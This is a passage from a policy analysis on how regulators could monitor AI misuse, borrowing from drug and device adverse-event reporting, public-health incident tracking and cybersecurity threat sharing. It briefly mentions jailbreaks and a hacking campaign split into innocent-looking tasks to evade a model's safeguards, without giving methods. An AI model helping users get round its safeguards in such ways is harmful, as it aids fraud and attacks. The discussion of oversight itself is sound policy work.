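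Doctors did not reliably report even the worst cases. The median share of serious reactions that went unreported was 80% in five studies of general practice and 95% in five hospital studies. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin dies and peels off. Only 4% of 674 episodes over six years were reported to the national monitoring programme. Reporting was much better in one Australian hospital, where staff had reported 71.6% of 81 cases of severe skin reactions.

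Because these rates are so uncertain, a regulator cannot work out the true number of cases from the number of reports. Thirty reports would imply 500 cases at the median under-reporting rate, about 170 at a rate of 82%, and 1,500 at 98%.

Doctors usually have little to gain from concealing a side effect, so much of this loss probably comes from lack of time or doubt about the cause. AI companies could avoid some of it because their software can count every flagged conversation automatically. But they have a stronger motive than doctors to withhold the results, and the evidence on drug manufacturers is more relevant to that problem.

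### How companies delay

Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic (2015), in *Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events*, examined whether drug companies meet the 15-day deadline. They compared the date each company gave for receiving the information with the date the FDA received the report, using 1,613,079 reports from January 2004 to June 2014.

Drug companies sent about 90% of the reports on time, and roughly 160,000 were late. Around 2.5% took more than 180 days, according to Healio's *Reporting of serious AEs to FDA often delayed by drug companies* (2015). California Healthline's *Drugmakers Failed To Report Within 15 Days Serious Side Effects* notes that companies sent about 88% of reports involving a death on time, compared with 91% of the others. The gap remained when the researchers took other factors into account.

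The difference is only about 2.5 percentage points, and it does not prove that companies held back reports of deaths on purpose, since deaths may, for instance, take longer to document. But the FDA does not ask companies to establish the cause before they report, and Marinovic and his colleagues saw no plausible practical reason for delays of several months.

Companies may have a worse record of meeting the deadline than the study found. A company can evade the deadline by classifying a serious reaction as non-serious or by misstating when it first heard of the case, and the FDA has sent warning letters about both practices. The study could not detect either because it relied on the companies' own dates and classifications.

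The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if the manufacturer fails to report. Stopping sales is a far heavier penalty than the $1 million in California's AI law. But Rita Redberg, who edited the journal that published the study, wrote in 2015 that "no disciplinary actions have been taken" over late reports. Withdrawing a useful drug would also hurt the patients who need it, which makes the threat hard to carry out over a reporting failure. Smaller penalties might work better if regulators impose them.

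Makers of medical devices have a worse record on deadlines. They must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that a device has malfunctioned or may have contributed to a death or serious injury. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 4.4 million reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. Only 71% were on time, while 13.5% were late, and most of the late reports took more than six months.

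The remaining 15.5%, or 685,094 reports, had missing or invalid dates. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* includes them in the more than 1.2 million reports it says missed the deadline. About 600,000 reports were demonstrably late. Nobody can tell how many of the undated ones were, so the deadline is hard to enforce if companies can leave the date blank.

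Device makers were less likely to be late in reporting deaths than other events. About 7% of death reports were late, compared with 13% of injury reports and 14% of malfunction reports. The pattern in the drug study may therefore not hold in other industries. Three manufacturers were responsible for more than half of the late reports, so a regulator could have made a large difference by visiting those three companies.

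Some drug companies have withheld information altogether. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers*, a study of very serious drug reactions, describes three manufacturers that paid 1.7 billion dollars in criminal fines, partly for failing to tell the FDA and doctors about serious reactions to four drugs. In 2010, lawyers discovered a manufacturer's 1993 report of tissue damage in mice given gadodiamide, a substance that makes medical scans clearer. A lawsuit can uncover what routine reporting missed, as with the Tumbler Ridge chat logs, but in the gadodiamide case this took 17 years.

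### The 80,000 reports at Roche

In 2012, British inspectors made a routine visit to the Swiss drug company Roche to check its safety-reporting system. At the time, Roche identified about 80,000 reports that it had never checked to see whether they should go to European authorities. They included 15,161 reports of deaths, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which coordinated the response.

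The reports came from an American programme that helped patients pay for Roche's medicines. Its staff recorded every death among participants, whatever the cause, partly because they had to manage insurance payments and deliveries. Many of these patients may have died of the disease they were taking the medicine for, but Roche had not assessed the reports, so nobody could say how many. The inspection also found problems with how Roche handled about 23,000 suspected reactions from elsewhere in its reporting systems and about 600 from clinical trials.

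The EMA ordered Roche to evaluate the whole backlog. It then reviewed 19 medicines with EU-wide approval and others that individual countries had approved, and found no important new safety concerns, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Roche Pharmacovigilance Inspection Results* (2013). The backlog seems to have contained little that would have changed medical advice, but regulators could not have known this without the review.

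The legal case lasted much longer, from October 2012, when the EMA opened an infringement procedure, to December 2017, when the European Commission closed it because Roche had fixed the problems (PharmTech, *Infringement Procedure Against Roche Closed by EU*, 2017). Roche accepted all the inspection findings (European Medicines Agency, *European Commission closes infringement procedure against Roche*). The EMA had explained the backlog publicly in 2012, but information from the infringement procedure was confidential (European Medicines Agency, *Infringement procedure against Roche*).

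The Roche case is closer to the position of AI companies than the studies of late reports are. Ma and Everhart could study only reports that eventually arrived. At Roche, staff in a programme with a different purpose held the information, and the regulator could not have found it through any statistical analysis of its own database. Similarly, an AI company's customer-support desk could receive complaints about scams or threats that never reach its misuse investigators.

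### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A drug company usually learns of a side effect from a doctor or patient, who can also report it directly to the regulator. With AI misuse, the first record is often on the developer's own computers, and the only other person who knows about it is the user. In June 2025, no independent observer had read the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations, so none could have reported them if OpenAI did not.

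Victims of AI misuse see the harm but often cannot connect it to a product. A woman who loses her savings to a fraudster rarely knows whether he wrote his messages with ChatGPT, Claude or by himself. Her complaint would not name a suspect product, as a valid drug report must. Banks, police and security companies may have other information about the case, and comparing overlapping sources can give some idea of how many cases they all missed.

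Patients also want their doctors to know what is wrong with them, whereas criminals hide their activity and change their methods when they are caught. If reports of a side effect fall after doctors start prescribing a drug more carefully, fewer patients are probably getting hurt. If a developer improves its scam detection and then finds fewer scams, the scammers may have given up, but they may also have learned to word their requests differently or switched to a model they can run on their own machines.

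A medicine usually keeps the same active ingredient for as long as it is on sale, so reports from many years can describe the same product. AI developers release new models several times a year and can change their safeguards in between, so a yearly report could combine several models with different weaknesses. Drug reports include the lot number, which helps investigators trace a bad batch. AI reports would need to identify the model and the version of the detection software so that regulators could tell which change had made things better or worse.

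Cause is also harder to establish for AI misuse than for drugs. The FDA asks whether a reaction stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug and whether it returned when the patient resumed. Investigators cannot rerun a murder without the chatbot, so they would have to judge whether the model's answers gave the attacker anything he could not have found elsewhere. They would need the answers to do that, and the deputy's file in the Florida case did not contain them.

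These differences also affect the proportional reporting ratio. A regulator could compare the share of one model's misuse reports that concerned biological weapons with the share for other models. This does not require user numbers, which companies are reluctant to publish. But a new classifier for biological questions would raise one developer's ratio, much as Anthropic's new classifier for abuse images added to its reports. Comparing two models from the same company, over the same weeks and with the same detection software, would be more reliable.

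The FDA also has power over companies before they sell a new drug, because they need its approval. An American AI developer can generally release a model without a licence, so a regulator has no approval to withdraw.

### Public-health methods for AI incidents

Despite these problems, several proposals borrow from medicine. Bommasani and colleagues recommended adverse event reporting for AI in their report to California's governor. They argued that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every harm, and that existing agencies could address some of the problems that reporting would uncover.

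Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, start from epidemics, where officials have to act on late and incomplete data. They point out that the number of AI incidents in a public database can rise because the technology has become more dangerous, because more people are using it, or because journalists are paying more attention. They try to separate these causes by adjusting the count for reporting delays, dividing it by a measure of use and correcting for media interest.

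The adjustment for delays scales up recent counts based on past reporting delays. If only a fifth of past incidents entered the database within a month, ten reports about last month suggest that about 50 incidents took place. This works only while the delays stay stable. If a scandal makes people report faster, the estimate will be too high.

Abraham and colleagues then assign each type of incident to one of six phases:

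1. No evidenced occurrence
2. Rare occurrence
3. Rapid expansion and unmitigated
4. Endemic and unmitigated
5. Endemic and mitigated
6. Rare and mitigated

They stress that the lack of evidence in the first phase does not show that the harm is absent. The third phase requires incidents to grow faster than use of the technology. If reported scams doubled while the number of conversations tripled, the rate of reported scams per conversation would fall by a third, even though a newspaper could truthfully say that reported scams had doubled.

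Abraham and colleagues tested the method on self-driving cars because California requires companies testing them on public roads to report collisions, and also has figures for the miles driven. This gave them a reliable rate to compare with the AI Incident Database, which relies mostly on news coverage. The database had 75 incidents over more than ten years, with an average reporting delay of 170 days, and more than half of the months had no incidents. The researchers concluded that statistical models could not determine the risk from such data, but that a panel of experts using the models alongside their own knowledge could choose a sensible phase.

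Their second test, on deepfakes, lacked a good denominator. They estimated use from the number of "stars" programmers had given eight popular deepfake projects on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Stars show programmers' interest, which may have little to do with how many fake videos criminals make. Chatbot developers could supply a far better denominator because they can count their users and conversations.

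Mandatory reporting may also be harder to apply to AI misuse than to self-driving cars. A company that failed to report a collision would risk some exposure, because a collision leaves a damaged car and often a witness, while a private conversation leaves neither. Even if companies had to report misuse, someone would still need to check whether they had looked for it.

Officials and journalists will probably draw conclusions whether or not the data are good. Abraham and colleagues describe how the AI Incident Database wrote in a blog post that deepfake fraud had become "a default business model". Four days later, *The Guardian* attributed a similar claim to a "study". An expert panel would at least have to explain how it reached its judgement, although Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that analysts might draw the boundaries between phases differently.

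### What an AI regulator could borrow

Drug companies' duty to assess incoming information would also work well for AI companies. A drug company must review reports from any source and have written procedures for doing so. Under EU law it also cannot refuse to consider reports of suspected reactions, as *Recording and reporting of suspected adverse reactions* sets out. An AI company with the same duty would have to assess flagged conversations, complaints from victims and warnings from researchers, and record why it dismissed any of them. A regulator would then have the reviewers' reasons in writing, though this would not settle whether OpenAI should have called the police in June 2025.

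American drug companies must keep records of adverse events for ten years, while Anthropic keeps flagged conversations for up to two years. Ten years would be hard to justify for complete conversations, which can contain far more private information than a drug report with a code in place of the patient's name. An AI company could keep records of its decisions and reasons for longer than the conversations.

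The drug rules also separate reporting from blame, whereas the EU's AI rules require a company to take a position on what caused the harm before it reports. Under a rule modelled on drug safety, a company would only have to consider whether someone had used its model in connection with a serious crime, and the rule would state that a report is not an admission. Plaintiffs could still use the facts in the report, so this protection is weaker than a safe harbour, a legal promise that information given in good faith will not be used against whoever gave it. But a company's lawyers would have one less reason to advise against reporting.

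Device regulation offers a way to handle near misses. About 65% of the reports that Everhart and colleagues studied concerned malfunctions rather than deaths or injuries. An AI law could similarly treat a serious failure of a model's safeguards as a reportable malfunction, even if no one was hurt.

Each report would need to include the date the company first learned of the case. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident, but the report only has to give the date of the incident itself. State officials could not repeat Ma's study with those reports, because they would not know when the 15 days began. Outside researchers could not repeat it either, because the reports are exempt from the public records law. Academics found the delays in drug and device reporting in data the FDA had collected, and the agency now publishes reports without patients' names.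 Misuse reports would need heavier redaction, but a regulator could publish the dates and categories.

Periodic reports could supply the denominators that are missing from companies' current disclosures. Every quarter, a developer could state how many conversations it handled, how many its software scanned and flagged, how many its staff reviewed, and what action they took. Following the American drug rule, it would also list the changes it had made since the last report, so that readers could connect a rise in cases to the new classifier that caused it. The developer would also have to review a random sample of unflagged conversations.

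If AI companies had a responsible officer, as drug companies do in the EU, the regulator would have someone to question about all this. The officer would need authority inside the company. If senior leaders can overrule staff who want to report a case, appointing an officer will change little unless the officer can report without the leaders' permission.

Inspectors could then compare the reports with the company's own systems by picking a week, asking for every flag from it, and following each one to a decision. They should also visit teams that do not work on misuse, since Roche's missing reports came from a programme that helped patients with payments. Such a visit could find a backlog of unreviewed flags that no published total would show.

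A regulator could use Sentinel's approach to answer new questions about AI misuse without collecting everyone's conversations. It could ask several developers how many users had sought help with a particular type of attack in the past month, and each company would search its own records and return a total. The weakness is that a developer would be searching for evidence against its own product, whereas the insurers and health systems that answer the FDA's questions do not make the drugs. An independent auditor would therefore have to check the developer's search.

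## How does cybersecurity share information about attacks?

In cybersecurity, companies share much of their information about attacks with each other, even when they compete, because the same hackers attack all of them. Security staff call this information threat intelligence. It describes attackers, their methods and the traces they leave, which helps others detect them. Drug companies, by contrast, mostly send their safety reports to a regulator. The largest AI developers have set up an exchange among themselves similar to the one in cybersecurity.

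### What defenders share, and through whom

Companies most often share indicators of compromise, which are technical traces suggesting that an attack is under way or has already succeeded, such as the address of a malicious website or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. They also describe attackers' methods, such as phoning a help desk and posing as an employee who has lost a password. Finally, they share vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software that an attacker can exploit. Someone who finds a vulnerability usually tells the software's maker first and publishes it once a fix exists.

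Indicators are the easiest to use, because software can block a web address without anyone having to understand the attack. They also go out of date fastest, because a hacker can register a new address in minutes but needs much longer to change his methods. Anthropic's report on the 2025 espionage campaign gave no indicators, but other AI companies could still learn from it to look for attacks split into small, innocent-looking tasks.

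Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre, which collects warnings from its members and passes them on. American banks set one up in 1999, and hospitals and electricity companies have their own. Security companies also trade intelligence in private groups such as the Cyber Threat Alliance. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs a free feed called Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS).

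### From one company's break-in to another's firewall

Suppose a clerk at a bank opens a fake invoice, and the malware inside it contacts a website that the hackers control. The bank's security team finds the connection in its logs and isolates the computer. The team now has two indicators, the website's address and the file's fingerprint.

Before sharing the indicators, the bank must remove any personal information it knows to be unrelated to the threat, such as the clerk's name. This rule comes from the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*. The bank then sends the indicators to AIS, directly or through the banks' sharing centre. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that each participant connects a server to its security equipment, so indicators can travel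 from machine to machine in real time. CISA needs the bank's consent before it tells other federal agencies where the indicators came from.

A hospital in another state receives the address, and its firewall starts to block the website. Its staff also search their old logs and find that one of the hospital's computers contacted the site two weeks ago, revealing a break-in they had missed. The US Treasury does much the same, according to IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), a joint review by seven inspectors general. Treasury analysts scan the department's network for each indicator, and if they find a threat that nobody else knows about, they can warn other agencies.

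The hospital learns almost nothing about the bank. The web address doesn't reveal how long the hackers were inside, whether staff ignored an alert, or whether the clerk's computer was missing an update. The hospital doesn't need those facts, but a banking regulator would want all of them.

### What the 2015 Act protects

A company that shares indicators takes some legal risks. Competitors that exchange information can face antitrust claims, customers can sue over how the company monitored its network, and journalists can request whatever it sent to the government. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to reduce these risks.

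The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to promptly dismiss lawsuits against private companies for monitoring systems or sharing indicators as the Act prescribes. The Act also exempts sharing indicators from antitrust law. Indicators that a company gives to the federal government are exempt from public records laws and keep any trade secret protection they had.

The Act also bars federal, state and local governments from using shared indicators to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement action. But agencies may use the indicators to inform new cybersecurity regulations, prevent a specific threat of death or serious harm, protect children, or prosecute crimes such as fraud and espionage.

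These protections cover the sharing, not the break-in itself. If hackers stole customers' data from the bank, the customers could still sue it over its poor security. But the Act creates no duty to warn anyone or to act on the indicators a company receives, so a hospital that got the address and did nothing would not have violated the Act. An earlier draft of the bill would have allowed lawsuits against companies for gross negligence or wilful misconduct while sharing or monitoring, but the final law has no such clause.

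Much of the debate in 2015 was about privacy. The joint review found no case in 2023 or 2024 of agencies sharing personal information unrelated to a threat. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that AI conversations could be shared with as little harm to privacy. A web address can be useful without naming anyone, whereas a conversation about a planned shooting is useful mainly because it identifies the person.

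AI companies could probably use the Act to share some of what they know. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, says the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but that Congress should add threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. The Act concerns threats to information systems, so information about a hacker's AI account would arguably qualify, but a user's questions to a chatbot about shooting people at a school would not. The government may use indicators shared under the Act to prevent deaths, but only if they are about a cyber threat.

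### Six weeks without the law

The Act expired on 30 September 2025 because Congress had not renewed it, and companies lost its protections. Congress revived it on 12 November and has since extended it for short periods. The extension of February 2026 applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to the law firm Wiley's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. The Act will expire again on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again.

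In *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, Starks (2026) reported at the start of November that 35 business groups had asked for the law to be renewed for ten more years. The House had put a ten-year renewal into its annual defence bill, but the Senate had not. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, says he will support a long renewal only if Congress also limits the government's contacts with social media companies about speech.

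The lapse of CISA 2015 was a rough test of how much companies need legal protection to share information. Companies kept sharing but had to reassess the risks, according to Data Protection Report's *Update CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025). A year later, Daniel hadn't seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more.

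If the protections had been essential, sharing should have dropped sharply in those six weeks. But companies may have expected Congress to renew the law and cover the gap, as it eventually did. They had also worked together for the previous ten years. The lapse suggests that an established group can keep sharing for a short period without a safe harbour, but a new group of AI companies might find it harder.

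### The government's feed lost most of its members

The best evidence on AIS comes from the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, whose 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, is the source of the figures below. The 2015 Act required inspectors general to report to Congress every two years, so outsiders can follow the feed's decline.

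| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1,732,389 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4,407,831 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4,584,463 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12,041,366 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9,888,099 |
| 2022 | 135 | 809,844 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1,052,596 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10,281,582 |

The number of participants outside the federal government fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024, from 252 to 87. The inspector general blamed CISA for doing too little to recruit and keep participants. An earlier review had recommended that the agency develop a strategy for this.

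The number of indicators fell by 93% from 2020 to 2022, mostly because one federal agency stopped contributing. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues* says the agency had security concerns about moving information from its own system into AIS. The recovery in 2024 also depended on one participant, a private cybersecurity platform that joined that March. It supplied 89% of the items in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the collection for federal agencies, more than 4 million in each. Without it, the total would have been under 2.3 million.

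The number of indicators had almost returned to its peak, but this overstated the programme's recovery. About a third as many organisations were taking part as at the peak, and one of them supplied most of the material. The count also doesn't measure quality. DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA had made limited progress in improving the quality of the information in 2019 and 2020, while the number of indicators nearly tripled.

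For the 2025 review, the inspector general asked 135 AIS participants for their views. Only 10 replied, all of them private organisations, and they found AIS useful. Participants that have stopped reading the feed are unlikely to answer a survey about it. AIS costs about 1 million dollars a month to run, which came to roughly 114,000 dollars per participant in 2024.

As AIS declined, companies may have moved their sharing to private groups or commercial services. But a government that relies on voluntary contributions can lose most of its information when one contributor leaves. An AI regulator would face a similar risk if it depended on voluntary briefings from OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish far more about misuse than most of their competitors.

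### Why governments added compulsory reports

In 2022, seven years after making it easier to share information about attacks, Congress passed a law to make reporting mandatory, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). Major attacks such as those on the software company SolarWinds and the Colonial fuel pipeline had shown how much the government depended on companies' cooperation. CIRCIA will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026).

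The duty to report starts only when CISA issues a final rule, and the agency missed Congress's deadline for doing so. It sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, according to *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (Paubox, 2026). *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in November that the review was still going on. More than four years after the law passed, no company has had to file a report under it, so nobody knows how well companies will comply.

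Other cybersecurity rules already apply. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has one for listed companies. The EU has the NIS2 Directive for operators of important services and the Cyber Resilience Act for makers of software and connected devices.

| | CIRCIA | SEC rule | NIS2 | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Operators of critical infrastructure | Listed companies | Operators in sectors such as energy, transport and health | Makers of software and connected devices |
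| Trigger | Substantial incident, or ransom payment | Incident that matters to investors | Significant incident | Vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or severe incident |
| First deadline | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom | 4 business days after deciding that it is material | 24 hours, then more detail within 72 | 24 hours, then more detail within 72 |
| Who learns of it | CISA | The public | National authorities | National response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency |
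| Status | Final rule under White House review in November 2026 | In force since December 2023 | National laws were due in October 2024 | Reporting start date set for 11 September 2026 |

The SEC's deadline starts when a company decides that an incident is material, so a slow decision postpones the report, although the rule requires companies to decide "without unreasonable delay". Some companies instead reported incidents they had not found to be material. In May 2024 an SEC official asked them to stop using the new form for those incidents, because investors could no longer tell which ones mattered.

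Companies' disclosures can also mislead. In October 2024 the SEC fined four technology companies between $990,000 and $4 million each for playing down how the SolarWinds hackers had affected them. Those cases rested on older securities law, but they show that regulators need some way to check what companies disclose. A criminal gang also tried to use the rule against one of its victims. In November 2023, a month before the deadline applied, it complained to the SEC that the victim had failed to report the gang's attack.

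In November 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 member states for not having fully written NIS2 into national law, and 19 of them had still not finished by the following May. These delays are better evidence of how quickly legislatures act than of whether companies report attacks. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty is too recent to provide much evidence.

Like the American data-breach laws, most of these rules put the duty on the victim, even when an AI company has the better record of the attack. The Cyber Resilience Act is a better model for AI misuse because it puts the duty on the maker of a product that attackers are exploiting. The maker must report within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, however little damage it has done, whereas California's AI law generally requires serious harm first. The Act mostly does not cover services that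 run on the provider's own computers, such as chatbots, but a legislature could impose the same duty on their providers. A provider would then have to report a technique that reliably gets its model to give weapons advice once people had started using it.

### What AI developers share with each other

The closest thing AI has to a sharing centre is the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that also argues for a high reporting threshold. Under their agreement of March 2025, its members share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes:

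- **Vulnerabilities:** for example, "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards.
- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who is behind them.
- **Capabilities of concern:** such as a model's ability to help make biological weapons, hack, or act on its own.

The agreement mainly concerns large risks to public safety and national security. Much everyday misuse falls outside it or is a borderline case. For example, a fraudster who pays for ChatGPT and asks it to polish his messages has not broken into a model, and he may not need a jailbreak. The three categories also don't obviously cover a violent user who might move to another company's chatbot after one company bans him.

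Members may use what they receive only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's brief of May 2026 lists nine permitted uses: detecting threats, monitoring for misuse, strengthening safeguards, fixing the member's own vulnerabilities, planning incident response, testing models, training them more safely, doing safety research and writing internal policies. The list, as the Forum summarises it, does not include telling a government. The restrictions make sense because a company won't reveal a weakness if a competitor can use it in an advertisement, but they also mean that the agreement was not designed to inform regulators.

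The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that exchanging security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols has helped members make their models safer. Members have also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which can serve a legitimate biologist or security researcher as well as an attacker.

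Neither the update nor the May brief contains figures, so readers can't learn how many items the members shared, how quickly they shared them, or which company contributed most. The Forum may have good reasons to keep the items secret, but it could publish totals without helping an attacker. AIS appeared to be doing well by one measure while its membership was collapsing, and the public knows this only because an inspector general counted. Without published totals, outsiders can't tell whether one company supplies 89% of what the Forum's members exchange.

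When the companies founded the Forum in July 2023, they gave it a mandate to build ways of sharing information "among companies, governments and relevant stakeholders". But in February 2026 the Forum's first priority was to bring in other AI developers, and it intended to build channels with governments "as needed".

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called on the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI information sharing and analysis centre, which would send warnings about AI-related security threats to operators of critical infrastructure. The plan gave no opening date. Neither the Congressional Research Service's review of sharing law in May 2026 nor the Forum's brief of the same month mentions the centre, so it was probably not doing much by then. Even a working centre would mainly help organisations such as hospitals and power companies defend themselves, and it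 would not be designed to find out how well AI companies handle dangerous users.

### Should sharing trigger a duty to report?

The Forum distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is continuous and voluntary, and it runs in several directions. In incident reporting, a company tells an authority about a specific event after it happens, usually because a law requires it. Incident response means containing the damage. The Forum argues that each needs its own design, and that a government that receives reports still needs staff who can act on them.

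The Forum's fear that reporting duties will discourage sharing is easiest to understand when the deadline runs from discovery, as California's does. Suppose a company finds a serious jailbreak on Monday and tells its competitors that afternoon. If the jailbreak later proves to be a reportable incident, the message is evidence that the company knew on Monday. Its lawyers may prefer to send nothing until they have worked out whether the law applies, and in the meantime the same jailbreak may work on the competitors' models.

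The companies that receive the warning face a similar problem, because a court might ask why they didn't fix the jailbreak once they knew about it. Some might prefer not to receive warnings. The 2015 Act deals with this by creating no duty to act on an indicator, and an AI law could do the same.

This is a good argument for leaving minor events out of the reporting rules, but a weaker one when the event is serious enough to report anyway. The company then has to tell the authorities whether or not it has told its competitors, and the message to competitors only makes it harder to conceal when it knew. A law could say that sharing neither creates nor removes a duty to report. Companies would still worry about the evidence their messages leave, but a legislature may reasonably decide that a regulator should be able to find out when a company learned of a serious incident.

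Under CIRCIA, regulators generally cannot bring an enforcement case based solely on a company's report, and plaintiffs cannot use the report in court. Both can still obtain the company's ordinary logs and emails, which existed before the report. If a company fails to report, CISA can subpoena the information and pass it to regulators or prosecutors, without the protections a report would have had.

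A broader safe harbour could protect negligence. If a law barred regulators from using anything a developer had told the Forum, a company that had ignored warnings about a user for months could describe the case to its competitors and then claim that the facts were protected. To prevent this, the law would have to protect only the message and leave the underlying records open to inspection. Even then, a company could argue for years about whether a document was part of the message or an underlying record.

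The members of a private exchange decide who may join, what they share and whether officials see any of it. If a legislature proposes compulsory reports, they can also warn that the new law would damage the exchange. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, said in a statement to a congressional hearing that he would not lobby for specific policies, partly because maintaining the Forum's channels mattered so much (Meserole, 2026). But the Forum's brief a month earlier had recommended narrow definitions for reporting laws, which would leave more of the information with its members.

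The Forum's members may be acting in good faith, since a regulator's presence could make engineers less frank. But the regulator could stay out of the daily exchange and still receive totals, or an independent auditor could check the totals. For cybersecurity, the Congressional Research Service also mentions the stronger option of requiring some companies that collect large amounts of threat information, such as cloud providers, to share it. AI developers are in a similar position, because each can observe many attackers at once.

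### A common attacker, and one's own mistakes

Sharing works well among banks because any of them could be attacked. If one bank's warning stops a theft at another, the second bank has a good reason to send a warning next time. The information is about the criminals, so sharing it rarely embarrasses the bank.

AI companies are in the same position when someone steals account keys, copies a model or shares a jailbreak. They have less to gain from sharing information when the victims are outsiders. If a gang uses three chatbots to defraud pensioners, the pensioners lose the money, and each company gains only a little from helping the other two catch the gang. The Forum's definition of threats fits this pattern, since it concerns attacks on the models themselves. Distillation, Daniel's example of what an updated law should cover, also threatens the developers' own business. An exchange that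 depends on members' interests will probably produce more information about threats to the developers than about fraud or violence.

It will produce even less information about the members' own failures, which the companies' published misuse reports also mostly leave out. In the ShinyHunters case, other AI companies would benefit from knowing which stolen keys the hackers used, but would gain much less from knowing whether anyone at Anthropic had dismissed an alert. Competitors also didn't need to know about OpenAI's decision on the Tumbler Ridge attacker to protect their own models.

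## What can regulators learn from sources outside the company?

Misuse of an AI model often harms people with no connection to the company that made it. A fraud victim loses money, a bank records the transfer, and police may later seize the fraudster's phone. The victim, bank and police have this evidence whether or not the AI company looked for misuse or reported it. But they usually cannot tell whether the criminal used an AI model, or which one.

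Other industries collect reports from many kinds of people. Wei and Heim cite a study of an emergency room in which staff reports most often revealed new incidents, but reports from patients, families and the hospital's risk managers also revealed some. The network that shares information about pesticides includes farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and most US state governments.

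### Victims and the public

Victims know when the harm happened and what they lost, and they may be able to tell that AI was involved. Wei and Heim mention a $25.6 million fraud from 2024, in which an employee in Hong Kong paid criminals after a video call with fake versions of his colleagues. The company later realized that the faces were fake, but people usually can't tell from a fake face whose software made it.

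California's public reporting channel is poorly suited to fraud victims because it accepts only critical safety incidents, which exclude almost all fraud. It also includes a question about whether the incident was associated with a company's internal use of a model, which a researcher or an employee might know but a defrauded pensioner would not.

A regulator that took reports from victims would have to accept incomplete ones. It could ask victims what happened and when, and request copies of any messages. If 300 people forwarded the same fraudulent text, the regulator could send it to the main developers and ask each to search its records for it. The search would fail if the fraudster had rewritten the text, used a model on his own computer, or written it so long ago that the developer had deleted the conversation. But it could connect a harm to a model even if nobody at the developer had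 noticed the fraudster.

China requires providers of generative AI to give users a way to report problems. Those complaints go to the company, so a regulator would still need a right to see them.

### Police and court files

Police who seize a suspect's phone or laptop may find his full conversations with a chatbot, including the replies that were missing from the Florida deputy's file. In January 2025, police in Las Vegas disclosed that a soldier who had blown up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel had asked ChatGPT about explosives. They learned this by investigating him after the explosion, without needing a warning from OpenAI.

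Courts can go further, because they can order a company to produce internal documents and make its staff testify. But police and courts rarely look at anyone's conversations before they have a suspect, and they spend more effort on a murder than on a failed scam. Their files will therefore overrepresent serious, completed crimes relative to misuse as a whole.

Police cases involving AI are also hard to count. Unless officers record the use of AI in a standard way, a regulator would have to read thousands of cases to find the relevant ones. It would help, and take little effort, to add two questions to police forms asking whether the suspect used an AI model and which one. The answers would still be incomplete, because officers often have no reason to check.

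### Security companies and online platforms

Break-ins leave records on the victim's computers. Hugging Face, for example, announced its break-in before OpenAI revealed whose agents were responsible. Security companies can compare such records across many customers, as in the Reuters account of criminals who used Cursor. Social media platforms can see which accounts post the same propaganda and how many people read it, which the chatbot's maker usually cannot.

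These organisations may not be able to tell whether a person or a model wrote a piece of malware, and they rarely see attacks that ended when a model refused to help. Security companies also sell protection against attacks, so they have a reason to emphasise alarming cases. A regulator should ask for the underlying logs before relying on their conclusions.

### Researchers who test models

Outside researchers can test how a model responds to harmful requests. Suppose they ask two models for help with fraud, and the first complies with 8% of requests and the second with 2%. The first has weaker safeguards, but the second could be involved in more fraud. If criminals make 1,000 similar requests to the first model and 10,000 to the second, the first will help with about 80 and the second with about 200.

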